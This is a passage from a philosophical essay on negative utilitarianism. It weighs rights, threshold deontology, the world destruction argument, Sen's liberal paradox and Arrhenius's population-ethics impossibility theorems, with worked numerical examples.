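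Defenders of rights also disagree about which rights are strict. Nozick thought that taxing earnings was on a par with forced labour, so on his view a government that taxed the rich to buy morphine for the poor would violate the rights of the rich. Rawls gave basic liberties such as freedom of conscience priority over economic gains, but he accepted taxation. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he suggested that meeting citizens' basic needs might come before even these liberties, at least as far as citizens must have those needs met to exercise them. Rawls's position is easier to accept, since a millionaire's claim to the last part of his income seems much weaker than a prisoner's claim against torture.

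### Chosen and imposed suffering

Suppose a climber sets out in winter knowing that she may lose some fingers to frostbite, and a believer goes without food and water from dawn to sunset every day for a month. Both will suffer by choice. Under the harm principle, other people may try to talk them out of it but may not stop them. A side constraint against using force on people leads to the same conclusion.

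A choice deserves less protection if the person doesn't know what she is choosing. Mill discussed a man about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. A passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. A park ranger could also stop the climber to tell her about an avalanche warning. If she understands the risk and still wants to go, the ranger should let her pass.

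Rawls's reason for leaving the believer alone does not depend on whether fasting is worthwhile. He argued in *Political Liberalism* that thoughtful people in free societies will always disagree about religion and the purpose of life, because the evidence is complicated, they weigh it differently, and they have had different experiences. He called this reasonable disagreement. Governments should therefore base their most important laws on reasons that citizens with different views could all reasonably accept. A law that forced everyone to fast would fail this test, and so would a ban on fasting based only on the belief that spiritual goods cannot make up for thirst.

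This argument does not depend on pluralism about values. Even negative utilitarians who were certain of their view would have to ask whether other citizens could reasonably reject a law based on it. They may find this frustrating, since they believe the law would prevent suffering that really is bad. But they would probably want the same protection from a government that was equally certain of a different view.

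Reasonable disagreement is a much weaker defence when somebody else has to suffer. If the believer makes his seven-year-old son go without water on a hot day, people may still disagree about whether the fast pleases God, but the boy is thirsty either way and didn't choose to fast. Mill's principle allows the authorities to protect him, and to protect adults from neighbours who beat anyone they see eating.

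Some cases fall in between. An employer might threaten to dismiss anyone who eats lunch during the fast. Nobody has used force, so on a narrow view of rights, the workers' fast might count as voluntary. Shklar's concern with private intimidation explains the problem better, because a worker afraid of losing her income has little real choice. The climber's choice can also affect others, since volunteers may risk their lives to rescue her, and her children may lose their mother. Mill thought that if a man's extravagance left him unable to support his family, society could punish him for the neglect but not for the extravagance. A government could likewise make climbers buy rescue insurance without forbidding them to climb.

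A defender of rights therefore doesn't have to accept World C as it is. If other people's violence causes the ten people's agony, the government may restrict that violence. If a disease causes it, then on Mill's view or Rawls's the government may tax the other 990 people to pay for treatment. But the government may not turn World C into World B by taking over everyone's choices. However, the economist Amartya Sen proved that protecting choices, even to a very limited extent, can conflict with what everybody prefers.

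### Rights and catastrophes

An absolute side constraint becomes harder to defend as the number of people who could be saved by violating it increases. Suppose torturing one prisoner would save a million people from equally terrible torture. Many people who would refuse to torture him to save ten would hesitate here. In a footnote, Nozick asked whether side constraints might give way to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", but said he hoped largely to avoid the question.

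Threshold deontology is an attempt to answer it. Deontologists believe that some actions are wrong even when they would have better results than the alternatives. Threshold deontologists agree, but they allow such actions when enough is at stake. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, who defends such a view, thinks it would be wrong to let a nuclear war happen in order to avoid torturing one innocent person.

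The table shows whether four rules allow torturing one prisoner, depending on whom it would save. The threshold is 1,000 people, and the disease is as painful as the torture.

| Who would be saved | Least suffering | Fewest violations | Absolute constraint | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people from torturers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ten people from a disease | Yes | No | No | No |
| A million people from torturers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
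| A million people from a disease | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Shklar's position is hard to classify. In 1982 she wrote that putting cruelty first left "nothing to excuse or forgive acts of cruelty". But Hall reports that in "The Liberalism of Fear" she allowed an exception for cruelty necessary to prevent greater cruelty. Taken literally, the exception would let an official torture one person to save ten from torture, but not to save a million from a disease.

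Hall suggests that a utilitarian who accepted Shklar's view would have to follow general rules, because arguments for useful cruelty are usually false or easy to abuse. An official who wants to torture a prisoner for information has to assume that the prisoner has it, that pain will make him tell the truth and that nothing else would work in time. If each assumption is independent and has an even chance of being true, all three will be true only one time in eight. This is an excellent reason never to legally permit officials to torture, but it doesn't explain what someone should do if all three assumptions are true.

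Critics such as Larry Alexander, another legal philosopher, object that any threshold is arbitrary. With a threshold of 1,000, torturing the prisoner is a terrible wrong if it saves 999 people but permissible if it saves 1,000, and it is hard to see how one extra person could make so much difference. Strangely, someone who wanted to save the 999 could also make the torture permissible by putting one more person in danger.

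Threshold deontologists can answer, as Knutsson did about extreme suffering, that the boundary is vague. Anyone who accepts this answer for extreme suffering should accept it for rights too, and rejecting it in either case is a reason to be suspicious of it in the other. The answer shows that a threshold doesn't need an exact number, but it doesn't explain why the prisoner's right should be decisive at ten people and give way at a million.

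A better version makes the threshold depend on which right is violated. The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm. Nearly everyone thinks this is permissible, even though only one life is at stake, because damaging property is far less serious than torture. One could require the harm prevented to be at least *m* times as great as the harm done to the victim. If *m* is 1,000, torturing one person is permissible only to save at least 1,000 people from equal torture, while a small theft is permissible to prevent a much smaller disaster.

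This view compares harms, but it differs from minimising suffering or violations because it still forbids torturing one person to save ten. It also allows for what Williams called a moral remainder. For example, Feinberg thought the hiker should pay for the furniture, since the owner did nothing to lose his right to it. A government that tortured someone to save a million people would owe him far more, and probably could not make up for the harm.

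Nobody has shown that *m* should be 1,000 instead of 100 or 10,000. But other views have similar problems. A weighted negative utilitarian has to choose *k*, and a pluralist has to decide which range of weights is reasonable. The only ways to avoid choosing a threshold for torture are to forbid it whatever the consequences or to allow it whenever it would save even slightly more people. Most people will find both harder to believe than an uncertain threshold.

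A more troubling problem is that thresholds apply to ordinary suffering as well as emergencies. Suppose painful experiments on twenty unwilling prisoners would lead to a drug that spared millions of future patients from agony, and researchers could find no volunteers. The benefit is far above the threshold, yet many people who would allow torture to prevent a nuclear war would still refuse to allow the experiments. They could limit the exception to sudden disasters, but it isn't clear why someone who will die in agony from a common disease has a weaker claim to help than someone whom a bomb will injure tomorrow.

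## Whether ending all life would be right if it ended suffering

Killing everybody painlessly would end all suffering. The philosopher Ninian Smart used this possibility to argue against negative utilitarianism in 1958, and his argument, now usually called the world destruction argument, is still the most common objection to the view. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had raised the same problem in 1955 for his own theory, which held that no good could make up for certain evils.

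Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. His argument has six steps:

1. According to negative utilitarianism, the right act is the one that leaves the least total suffering.
2. If the ruler does nothing, people now alive will suffer at least a little before they die.
3. Using the weapon would prevent that suffering and cause none.
4. So if negative utilitarianism is true, the ruler ought to use the weapon.
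5. Using it would be wicked.
6. So negative utilitarianism is false.

Smart thought the view was wrong about single killings too. If only suffering counts, a painless murder benefits the victim, and it is irrational to mourn for him. Even a painful murder would benefit most people, because toothache and illness will cause them more pain than a knife in the back would. The state could even license killings, as long as they didn't spread fear or leave families without an income.

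Smart doubted that Popper's other two principles, tolerance and the fight against tyranny, would stop the ruler. He thought the reason to oppose even a kind tyrant was that tyranny leads to misery in the long run, and the weapon would leave no one alive to suffer it. Anyone who values tolerance and freedom for their own sake will reject this reply, because it works only if they matter solely for their effects.

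### A better world and a permitted act

Step 1 relies on the claim that the right act is always the one with the best outcome. Knutsson rejects that claim, so he can think an empty world would be best and still agree with Smart that the ruler would do wrong.

This means Knutsson doesn't have to recommend murder, but his ranking of worlds is still open to objection. If the weapon went off by accident, nobody would have done anything wrong, but most people would still think something terrible had happened. Someone who thinks an empty world is best has to say that the accident improved things, and many people will reject that claim as firmly as they reject the killing.

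Step 3 is also uncertain. If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering, perhaps in greater numbers, and nobody would be left to help them. Even if all sentient life on Earth disappeared, beings that can suffer might evolve again. The argument is stronger if the weapon would end all sentient life permanently, so the rest of this section assumes that it would.

The argument affects some versions of negative utilitarianism more than others. On the strict and lexical versions, the ruler should use the weapon even to prevent a single headache. On a threshold version, he should use it only if somebody would otherwise suffer extremely, as somebody certainly would in the real world. On a weighted version with *k* at 3, he should use it only if future happiness would be less than three times future suffering.

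### Killing everyone and replacing them

Classical utilitarians have often used Smart's argument to recommend their own theory. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies that they face a similar problem. Suppose someone could painlessly kill everybody and fill the Earth with new beings whose total happiness, minus their suffering, would be slightly greater than that of the beings they replaced. A classical utilitarian has to conclude that this would be right. Dale Jamieson described this "replacement argument" in 1984, but according to Knutsson, academic philosophers have barely mentioned it since, though they still cite Smart's.

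The two arguments match closely. A negative utilitarian would have to destroy a paradise to prevent one brief, mild pain. A classical utilitarian would have to destroy a paradise with no pain at all if its replacement would be slightly happier. In some situations only the classical utilitarian must favour killing, as in this example with invented numbers:

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
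|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alone | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill and replace everyone | 900 | 300 | 600 |

If the options are to leave everyone alone, kill everyone, or kill everyone and replace them, a negative utilitarian must kill everyone without replacing them, and a classical utilitarian must kill and replace them. But if the only options are to leave people alone or replace them, the negative utilitarian must leave them alone, because the replacements would suffer more.

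A classical utilitarian might also have to favour killing without replacement. J. J. C. Smart thought this could happen only if sentient beings were inevitably, or at least mostly, more miserable than happy, as Schopenhauer believed. Knutsson points out that the answer depends on total future wellbeing, including that of animals, not on how most beings alive today are faring. He cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave cows raised for meat 6 and 2, but caged hens, which are far more numerous, −8 and −7. These are only two people's judgements, and Knutsson thinks some are too optimistic.

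Knutsson goes further and argues that killing to prevent suffering is less objectionable than killing to create happiness. People accept that a vet may put down an injured animal, or that a police officer may shoot somebody who is about to commit a murder, but not that anyone may kill a person to make room for a happier one. However, the police officer shoots an attacker, and the vet helps an animal that has little but pain ahead of it. Smart's ruler would mostly kill people who threaten nobody and want to live. Knutsson's examples show that preventing suffering is a better reason for killing than creating happiness, but not that it is a good enough reason in the ruler's case.

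### Can classical utilitarians answer?

Some classical utilitarians may accept the conclusion. If only experiences matter, and it makes no difference whose they are, then replacing people with happier ones is an improvement, and people's horror at the idea may be a leftover from evolution. In an appendix to a draft of his paper, Knutsson (2017) discusses a similar claim by the utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who thinks a doctor should kill one healthy patient if her organs would save five others and there were no bad side effects. Tännsjö attributes people's resistance to an instinctive reluctance to kill by physical force. But a negative utilitarian can dismiss the horror of Smart's example in the same way. Knutsson knows of no argument that people's intuitions are more reliable about one kind of killing than about the other.

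Another reply is that a utilitarian must act on probabilities. Nobody could be sure that the replacements would be happier, and a failed attempt would be a catastrophe. A negative utilitarian can again give much the same reply about the weapon.

A more promising reply is that the existing population deserves a place even in a future full of happier beings. If the universe contains billions of galaxies, leaving one solar system to the people already here would give up only a tiny share of the possible happiness. Most people will find this sensible, but a strict classical utilitarian would still prefer to use that solar system for happier beings too, if doing so added any happiness. Anyone who refuses because the inhabitants have a claim to it has added a second value, or a right, to the theory.

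A utilitarian could also aim for the highest average lifetime happiness, counting the dead as well as the living. Suppose ten people would each have 80 units of happiness over a full life, but only 40 if someone killed them halfway through. Replacing them with ten people who have 90 units each would lower the average from 80 to 65, so the killing would be wrong. But with 990 such replacements, the average would rise to 89.5, and the killing would be right. Averaging therefore raises the number of replacements needed to justify the killing but doesn't rule it out.

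Knutsson's reply therefore succeeds against classical utilitarians who reject negative utilitarianism because of Smart's argument but ignore the version that applies to their own theory. It doesn't make killing everyone more acceptable, and it doesn't work against someone who believes in rights and rejects both theories for the same reason. The theories also still differ, because a classical utilitarian counts a victim's future happiness as a reason to spare her, although greater happiness elsewhere can outweigh it. For a strict negative utilitarian, the only reason her future could give for sparing her is that it would mean less suffering for other people.

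### Autonomy as a second basic need

In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) revises negative utilitarianism so that it no longer supports forced extinction. He still gives no weight to happiness, but he recognises two fundamental needs instead of one. All sentient beings need to avoid suffering, and autonomous beings also need to run their own lives. He claims that frustrating the need for autonomy is bad in itself, and as bad as frustrating the need to avoid suffering. Someone who wants to go on living therefore has a claim to do so even if her death would reduce suffering.

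Häyry works out people's duties by asking a series of questions:

1. Does something frustrate a fundamental need? Wanting a new phone every other year doesn't count.
2. Is the individual or group affected autonomous, and in what way?
3. Do they accept the frustration? If so, nobody has a duty to step in.
4. Can they avoid it themselves? If so, it would be prudent to do so, but they have no moral duty. If not, others have a provisional duty to help.
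5. Would helping frustrate somebody else's fundamental needs? If so, the theory gives no verdict, and people must examine the case using other considerations, such as common sense and proportionality.

Continued existence will certainly frustrate many needs, but Häyry thinks humanity can choose to accept this. If it does, the inquiry stops at the third question, and a person with a "Big Red Button" that would make humanity disappear has no duty to press it. In his view, people who disagree may end their own lives, but not the lives of those who want to survive. If all humans agreed to die out, the inquiry would stop at the fourth question, and Häyry thinks their decision would be rational but not morally required. He also opposes exterminating other sentient animals, because they generally behave as though they want to survive.

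Häyry is left with a strong provisional duty not to have children. A child will suffer and will sometimes be unable to live as she wants, and nobody can ask her beforehand whether she accepts this. But forbidding people to have children would frustrate their autonomy, so Häyry leaves the final judgement to further inquiry. If everyone followed the duty, humanity would gradually die out without anyone being killed. Häyry would try to persuade people to follow it but would not force them.

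Adding autonomy to the theory does not by itself rule out pressing the button. If the aim were to minimise frustrated needs of both kinds, pressing it would override the wishes of everyone alive today but prevent every violation of autonomy in later generations, so the total would almost certainly be smaller. Häyry's theory rules out pressing the button because he refuses to weigh one person's frustrations against another's, a refusal he openly describes as a side constraint. His theory is therefore closer to a theory of rights than its name suggests.

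He also treats humanity too much like a single person. Billions of people want to go on living, but some people among them are in agony they do not accept and cannot escape. Their needs conflict with everyone else's, so the case should go on to the fifth question, which the theory does not settle. We would presumably still judge by common sense that pressing the button is wrong, but that judgment would not come from the theory.

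### Akerma's island

Akerma, in *On Matti Häyry's "Exit Duty Generator"*, thinks the revision is unnecessary because losing one's autonomy is already a form of suffering. He accuses Häyry of reducing suffering to physical pain, which is unfair because Häyry explicitly includes anguish. They really disagree about whether violations of autonomy matter when nobody notices them, and Akerma believes they do not.

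Akerma imagines being stranded on an island and suffering. Somebody kills him instantly out of pity, although he has written in his diary that he wants to go on living. If his family never finds out, Akerma says, nobody has been harmed. He extends this to the whole planet. If a scientist destroyed the Earth in a thousandth of a second, no one would have time to notice, and afterwards there would be no one whose wishes she had violated. Akerma accepts that murdering one person during a robbery would be more reprehensible than this, because it would affect the rest of society, though he calls this result "grotesquely counterintuitive". He would not press a button to destroy the Earth himself, but only because it might not work and because he couldn't overcome his instinct for self-preservation.

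The islander is in much the same position as the hermit whose doctor drugs her tea, except that the islander dies. Akerma's answer is consistent, and it shows what follows if autonomy matters only when people feel its loss. Most people will take it as a reason to agree with Häyry that autonomy matters independently.

Akerma's main reason for his answer also implies that killing the islander out of pity does him no good. Akerma argues that death doesn't make the islander worse off, because the islander no longer exists. But then death can't make him better off either. If Akerma replies that the islander is better off because he avoids the pain he would have felt, it is hard to deny that someone with a good life ahead is worse off for missing it. Akerma could still deny it by claiming, as Knutsson does, that nothing is positively good for anyone, but that claim needs its own defence.

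### What would make the killing wrong

Other people have tried to explain, without adopting Häyry's theory, why nobody should carry out Smart's plan. Some of their explanations apply only to real-world attempts, which could go wrong, while others would apply even if the killing were certain to succeed.

Knutsson mentions that an attempt to end all life would be extremely difficult, and that people with unusual aims usually achieve more by compromising with others than by threatening them. These are very good practical reasons never to try, and they apply to negative and classical utilitarians alike. But they do not apply to Smart's ruler, whose weapon cannot fail. A person with only practical objections must therefore regret that real weapons are less reliable.

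Utilitarians can strengthen the practical case by advising people to develop a character that would never consider mass killing. Knutsson doubts that this answers Smart, because the killing would still be right by the utilitarian standard. The advice also may not suit everyone, since a president or dictator with unusual power might achieve better results by being willing to make an exception. If people should ever stop to calculate, they should surely do so when the stakes are this high.

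The essay *What are minimalist views?* points out that someone who wants to minimise what is bad can also count violence or violation as bad in itself. This explains something wrong with the killing, whether or not it succeeds. But it has the same problem as adding autonomy to the total. Most of the violence in history may still be to come, and killing everyone now would prevent it.

Ninian Smart's own explanation was that the lives destroyed would probably contain a great deal of happiness. Losing that happiness from the world would make even a painless accident a tragedy, but it doesn't fully explain why killing is wrong, because someone who replaced the victims with happier people would more than make up for the loss. The explanation works better if the loss is the victim's. On what philosophers call the deprivation account, death is bad for a person because of the good things she would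 otherwise have had, and other people's happiness does not give those back to her. But if her future would have been mostly miserable, this account gives no reason against killing her, even if she wants to live.

### Is life good apart from what it contains?

Perhaps being alive is good even when life is going badly. Thomas Nagel wrote in 1970 that experience itself is "emphatically positive", so a life can be worth living even if its bad elements outweigh its good ones. Ninian Smart wondered in a footnote whether conscious experience is so remarkable that it would be wrong to deprive the unborn of it, though he found the metaphysics odd.

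Lee, in *The Neutrality of Life*, argues that life itself is neither good nor bad, and that only its contents count. If life itself adds value, the amount must depend somehow on how long the life lasts. Let *t* be its length in years and *V* the value that life itself adds. Lee considers three main possibilities:

- ***V* = *at***, so that every year adds the same amount. An endless life of grey, neutral experience would then be better than an excellent life of normal length.
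- ***V* = *b***, so that every life gets the same amount. If *b* can make up for 73 mildly bad years, it can also make up for almost the same total of misery packed into one minute. That minute would be unimaginably horrible, yet the life would be worth living.
- ***V* = *ct*/(*t* + *n*)**, so that the value rises towards a limit *c* and reaches half of it after *n* years.

The last possibility has milder forms of both problems, though it looks like a reasonable compromise. Suppose *c* is 100 and *n* is 73. A 73-year life gets 50 units from life itself. If its contents are worth another 49, it scores 99, less than the 100 units of an endless grey life. A one-year life gets about 1.35 units from life itself, so it is worth living even if its contents are worth −1.3. Yet a 73-year life at −0.7 per year is not worth living, even though it is much less bad at any given time. A larger *n* makes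 the endless grey life look even better, and a smaller *n* makes short, agonising lives worth living.

A pluralist could avoid these results by denying that the value of life and the value of its contents can be measured on the same scale. Lee answers that the pluralist could then no longer claim that the goodness of life makes up for a bad life's contents. The pluralist may accept this, because her argument here requires only that something valuable is lost when everyone dies. But that loss would not explain why killing people is wrong if others replace them, since the new lives would have the same value.

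Lee's conclusion doesn't make killing acceptable either. He notes that there could be a right to life even if life itself is neutral, because people need to be alive to have anything good. His argument also allows that death may be bad because it deprives people of good things. It removes one reason for thinking that an empty world would lack something, but such a world would still lack the happiness, freedom and friendship that lives contain.

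### Side constraints and an asteroid

A side constraint against killing explains most directly why the ruler would do wrong. Each victim has a claim against him, which neither preventing suffering nor creating happier people cancels. This explanation does not depend on whether the weapon might fail or whether anyone would notice, and even someone who thinks an empty world would be best can accept it. People who think constraints have thresholds must say whether enough suffering could ever override this one, but they can reasonably set the threshold far higher for killing everyone than for torturing one person.

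However, a constraint on killing does not explain why people should prevent everybody's death. Suppose an asteroid is about to kill all sentient life painlessly, and one astronomer can deflect it by pressing a button. If she does nothing, she has not killed anyone, yet nearly everyone would think she ought to press the button.

Someone who values happiness, freedom or varied lives for their own sake can easily explain why the astronomer should save people from the asteroid, but Häyry's theory has more trouble. On his theory, the astronomer has a provisional duty to help because people don't accept their deaths and cannot prevent them alone. But saving them would also allow future generations to be born and to suffer, so by Häyry's own reasoning about children, the case seems to need further inquiry. A person who thinks an empty world is best could add a duty to rescue people who want to live,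 but that duty would have to outweigh all the suffering that the asteroid would have prevented.

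## Formal results on liberty, population and suffering

Arguments about Smart's ruler and the asteroid depend on how people react to a single case, and somebody who dislikes the verdict can dispute the details. Economists and philosophers also write down several conditions that each seem modest, then prove that no ranking of outcomes can meet them all. Anyone who accepts the proof has to say which condition is false.

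### Two readers and one book

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, imagined two men, one prudish and one lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a D. H. Lawrence novel that was notorious for its sex scenes. The prude would like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would enjoy reading it, but he would enjoy even more the thought of the prude having to read it.

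| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

Sen looked for a rule that turns people's preferences into a ranking of outcomes for society. He set three conditions:

- **Unrestricted preferences:** the rule works whatever people happen to prefer.
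- **The Pareto principle**, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto: if everyone prefers one outcome to another, it ranks higher.
- **Minimal liberty:** at least two people each have a pair of outcomes between which their own preference decides. If you want pink walls in your house instead of white ones, for example, pink ranks higher even if most of your neighbours would prefer white.

The conflict takes three steps:

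1. "Nobody reads it" and "the prude reads it" differ only in what the prude does. He prefers not to read it, so by minimal liberty "nobody" ranks above "the prude".
2. "The lewd man reads it" and "nobody reads it" differ only in what the lewd man does. He prefers to read it, so "the lewd man" ranks above "nobody".
3. Both men prefer "the prude" to "the lewd man", so by the Pareto principle "the prude" ranks above "the lewd man".

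The ranking goes round in a circle. Whichever outcome society chooses, another one ranks higher.

The same conflict can arise with more than one book. Suppose Ann may decide between *a* and *b*, and Ben between *c* and *d*. Ann prefers, in order, *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*, and Ben prefers *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. Liberty then requires ranking *a* above *b*, as Ann does, and *c* above *d*, as Ben does. Both of them prefer *b* to *c* and *d* to *a*, so the Pareto principle requires those rankings too, and the four rankings again form a cycle.

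Ranking outcomes by total suffering never produces a cycle, but it can violate individual liberty. Suppose a book is read by a prude, by a lewd man or by nobody. The prude suffers 0 units if nobody reads it, 5 if he reads it and 8 if the lewd man does, while the lewd man suffers 6, 0 and 2 in the same cases. The totals are 6, 5 and 10, so the best outcome is for the prude to read the book, even though he would rather nobody did. The worst is for the lewd man to read it, which he prefers to nobody reading it.

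Sen thought that people with liberal values might sometimes have to give up the Pareto principle. That is reasonable here, because each man cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself. If society ignored these meddlesome preferences, only the first two steps would remain, and the lewd man would get the book.

Another response is to drop the first condition and assume that people do not have such preferences. But a society with many ways of life will contain many people who disapprove of their neighbours, and they are part of the reason anyone needs liberty. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, finds a similar paradox for the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican idea of freedom, on which people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them. He argues that restricting preferences does not easily resolve this paradox, which makes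 sense, since a republican wants people to be secure whatever their neighbours want. Some people also hoped that the paradox would weaken if the theory allowed people to describe and understand the same events differently. According to Mapping Ignorance, a science and philosophy blog, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle even then.

Nozick replied that rights give each man control over whether he reads the book, rather than ranking outcomes, and the outcome is whatever results from their choices. If both do as they like, the lewd man reads it, though both would prefer that the prude read it instead. They are free to make that deal, but someone would have to watch the prude read to enforce it. Nozick's view removes the contradiction, but liberty can still lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than another.

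### One person is enough

An invented example, simpler than Sen's, brings suffering in directly. A woman wants a large tattoo across her ribs. It will cause her 5 units of suffering. Without it she will suffer none, because she will soon forget the idea. Nobody else will ever see the tattoo or care about it. Now take two conditions:

- **Respect for choice:** if two outcomes differ only in one person's life, the outcome she prefers ranks higher.
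- **Less suffering:** an outcome with less suffering always ranks higher.

The outcome with the tattoo ranks higher under the first condition, because she prefers it, but lower under the second. No ranking can satisfy both conditions unless people never prefer the more painful of two options. If she were the only person alive, Less suffering would also conflict with the Pareto principle, because everyone would prefer the tattoo.

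A suffering-focused thinker could discount suffering that the sufferer accepts, counting each unit of it as *d* units. The tattoo then counts as 5*d*, and the contradiction disappears only when *d* is zero. The two outcomes then tie on suffering, and her choice can decide between them. But a theory that gives no weight to 5 accepted units must also give none to 500, even if she accepts them out of self-hatred or because a fraud has promised her a cure. A theorist can require acceptance to be informed and sane, but then, as in the hermit's case, choice matters for more than its effects.

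Restricting preferences is less attractive here than in Sen's case. It seems fair to ignore the prude's wish to control what another man reads, but the woman's wish concerns only her own skin and is the kind that liberty protects.

Treating her right as a side constraint works better. Someone can then believe, as Knutsson might, that the world without the tattoo is better but that nobody may stop her from getting it. However, her choice then adds nothing to the value of the outcome. If the tattoo studio burned down with nobody hurt, her friends would have to regard its closure as an improvement. Someone who thinks freedom makes a world better, and not only that people should leave each other alone, will find this inadequate. That person should drop the word "always" from Less suffering and say that less suffering is better when freedom is equal.

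### Ten miserable lives and a crowd

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved six theorems in population ethics. Thomas (2016) gives short proofs of all six in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, and the fifth is the most clearly relevant to the present question.

Let *n*[*w*] stand for *n* people whose lives as a whole have welfare level *w*. A life at level 0 is neutral for the person who lives it. Lives at levels 1 to 3 are barely worth living, a life at level *A* is excellent, and a life at level *z* is terrible. The difference between one level and the next is tiny, about as much as somebody gains from eating a gram of chocolate. The theorem has four conditions:

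- **Dominance:** if two populations are the same size and everyone within each is equally well off, the one with the higher welfare level is better.
- **Addition:** improving the lives of everyone who already exists, while adding people whose lives are worth living, does not make things worse.
- **Non-elitism:** a slight loss to one person is acceptable if it raises enough worse-off people to that person's new level.
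- **Limited priority**, which Arrhenius calls "General Non-Extreme Priority": a slight loss to one person, however badly off, is acceptable if it raises enough other people from lives barely worth living to excellent ones.

The argument starts with 1,000 excellent lives. In the list below, the second population is better than the first, and each later one is at least as good as the one before it. *B* and *C* are numbers of people, chosen large enough for the later steps to work.

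1. 1,000[*A*].
2. 1,000[*A* + 1], by Dominance.
3. 1,000[*A* + 2] and (10 + *B* + *C*)[1], by Addition.
4. (1,000 + *B*)[*A* + 2], 10[*z*] and *C*[1], by Limited priority. Ten of the new people sink into misery through a long series of slight losses, while *B* others rise to excellent lives.
5. 10[*z*] and (1,000 + *B* + *C*)[3], by Non-elitism. Everyone with an excellent life sinks to level 3, and the *C* people rise to it.

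So a population of ten terrible lives and a huge number of lives barely worth living is better than a population of a thousand excellent lives. The same proof works for any number of terrible lives and any level of misery. Arrhenius calls this the Very Repugnant Conclusion because it adds miserable people to Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, in which a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a population of excellent ones.

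The theorem's limited priority condition restricts how much extra weight a theory may give to people who are suffering or otherwise badly off, and most people who reject the theorem's conclusion do so because it gives the badly off too little weight. The table shows what several theories give up if suffering means negative lifetime welfare.

| Theory | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Nothing, so it implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion |
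| Weighted negative utilitarianism | Nothing, so it implies the same conclusion |
| Average utilitarianism | Addition |
| Lexical and threshold negative utilitarianism | Limited priority |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | Limited priority and Dominance |

The weighted view does surprisingly little to protect the ten people with terrible lives. If an excellent life counts as 100 units and a terrible one as −100, a classical utilitarian needs 33,667 people at level 3 to make up for the ten terrible lives and beat the original thousand excellent ones. A weighted negative utilitarian who counts suffering three times as much (*k* = 3) needs 34,334, about 2 per cent more. The extra weight raises the number of people needed but still allows the ten terrible lives to be outweighed.

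Knutsson observes that most of Arrhenius's theorems assume that a satisfactory theory must let gains for people who are already well off make up for other people's misery. He rejects this assumption, so he does not share the common opinion that population ethics has no satisfactory theory. Rejecting a premise is a legitimate reply to a proof. But Limited priority assumes little in one respect, because it concerns a single slight loss. To reject it, a defender of a threshold must hold that at some point a loss worth a gram of chocolate matters more than turning any number of barely tolerable lives into excellent ones.

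Even that may be avoidable. Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, points out that the theorems assume that a finite series of slight steps connects any two welfare levels. If no such series leads from a good life to a terrible one, a lexical view can satisfy every condition, because no slight loss crosses the boundary. The same issue arises in Ord's series of pains between agony and a pinprick. But Thornley thinks this solution has little practical value, because real actions have uncertain results and he proves similar theorems about risky prospects without the assumption.

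Others may prefer to reject Addition, the most disputed of the four conditions, since it can require people to welcome a vast number of dreary lives. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore replaces it with a weaker condition. It requires that, for some number of sufficiently terrible lives, adding any number of people with lives worth living would be at least as good as adding those terrible lives. Average utilitarianism fails even this test. Suppose 1,000 people have a welfare level of 80. Adding one person at −100 reduces the average to about 79.8, while adding 1,000 people at 10 reduces it to 45, so average utilitarianism implies that adding the person in torment is better. Thomas found a mistake in the proof of this later theorem. The corrected version has a slightly weaker conclusion, which he considers nearly as repugnant.

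Valuing freedom or variety as well as welfare does not automatically resolve the conflict between Arrhenius's conditions. The conditions apply when other things are equal, so they still conflict if all the populations are equally free and equally varied. Arrhenius's *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000) discusses how such results might extend to pluralist theories. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) applies the theorems to AI and suggests that there are more of them about welfare than about freedom only because people have studied welfare mathematically for longer.

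### From many tortured lives to one

Arrhenius's theorem puts pressure on people who give suffering strict priority. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that similar reasoning can also lead towards strict priority. His argument concerns tortured lives, which are full of agony, and lousy lives, which are only just not worth living. It has five premises:

1. **Completeness:** of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other.
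2. **Transitivity:** if *X* is at least as good as *Y*, and *Y* is at least as good as *Z*, then *X* is at least as good as *Z*.
3. **Separability:** people who exist in both of two outcomes, and are equally well off in both, make no difference to which outcome is better.
4. **Torture is worse:** some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of lousy lives.
5. **Good lives can always be outweighed:** for any group of good lives, however excellent, adding it together with enough lousy lives makes things worse.

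The first four premises alone imply, surprisingly, that one tortured life is worse than any number of lousy lives. Suppose instead that one tortured life were at least as good as some number *k* of lousy lives. By Separability, replacing *k* lousy lives with one tortured life would never make things worse, whoever else existed. Repeating the replacement ten billion times would show that ten billion tortured lives are at least as good as ten billion × *k* lousy ones, which contradicts premise 4.

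For any group of good lives, some number of lousy lives would make the combined addition bad overall (premise 5). One tortured life is worse than all those lousy lives, so adding it instead would be even worse. Therefore no number of good lives, however blissful, can make up for a single tortured life added with them. This is a threshold version of negative utilitarianism about outcomes, and it follows without assuming at the start that suffering comes first.

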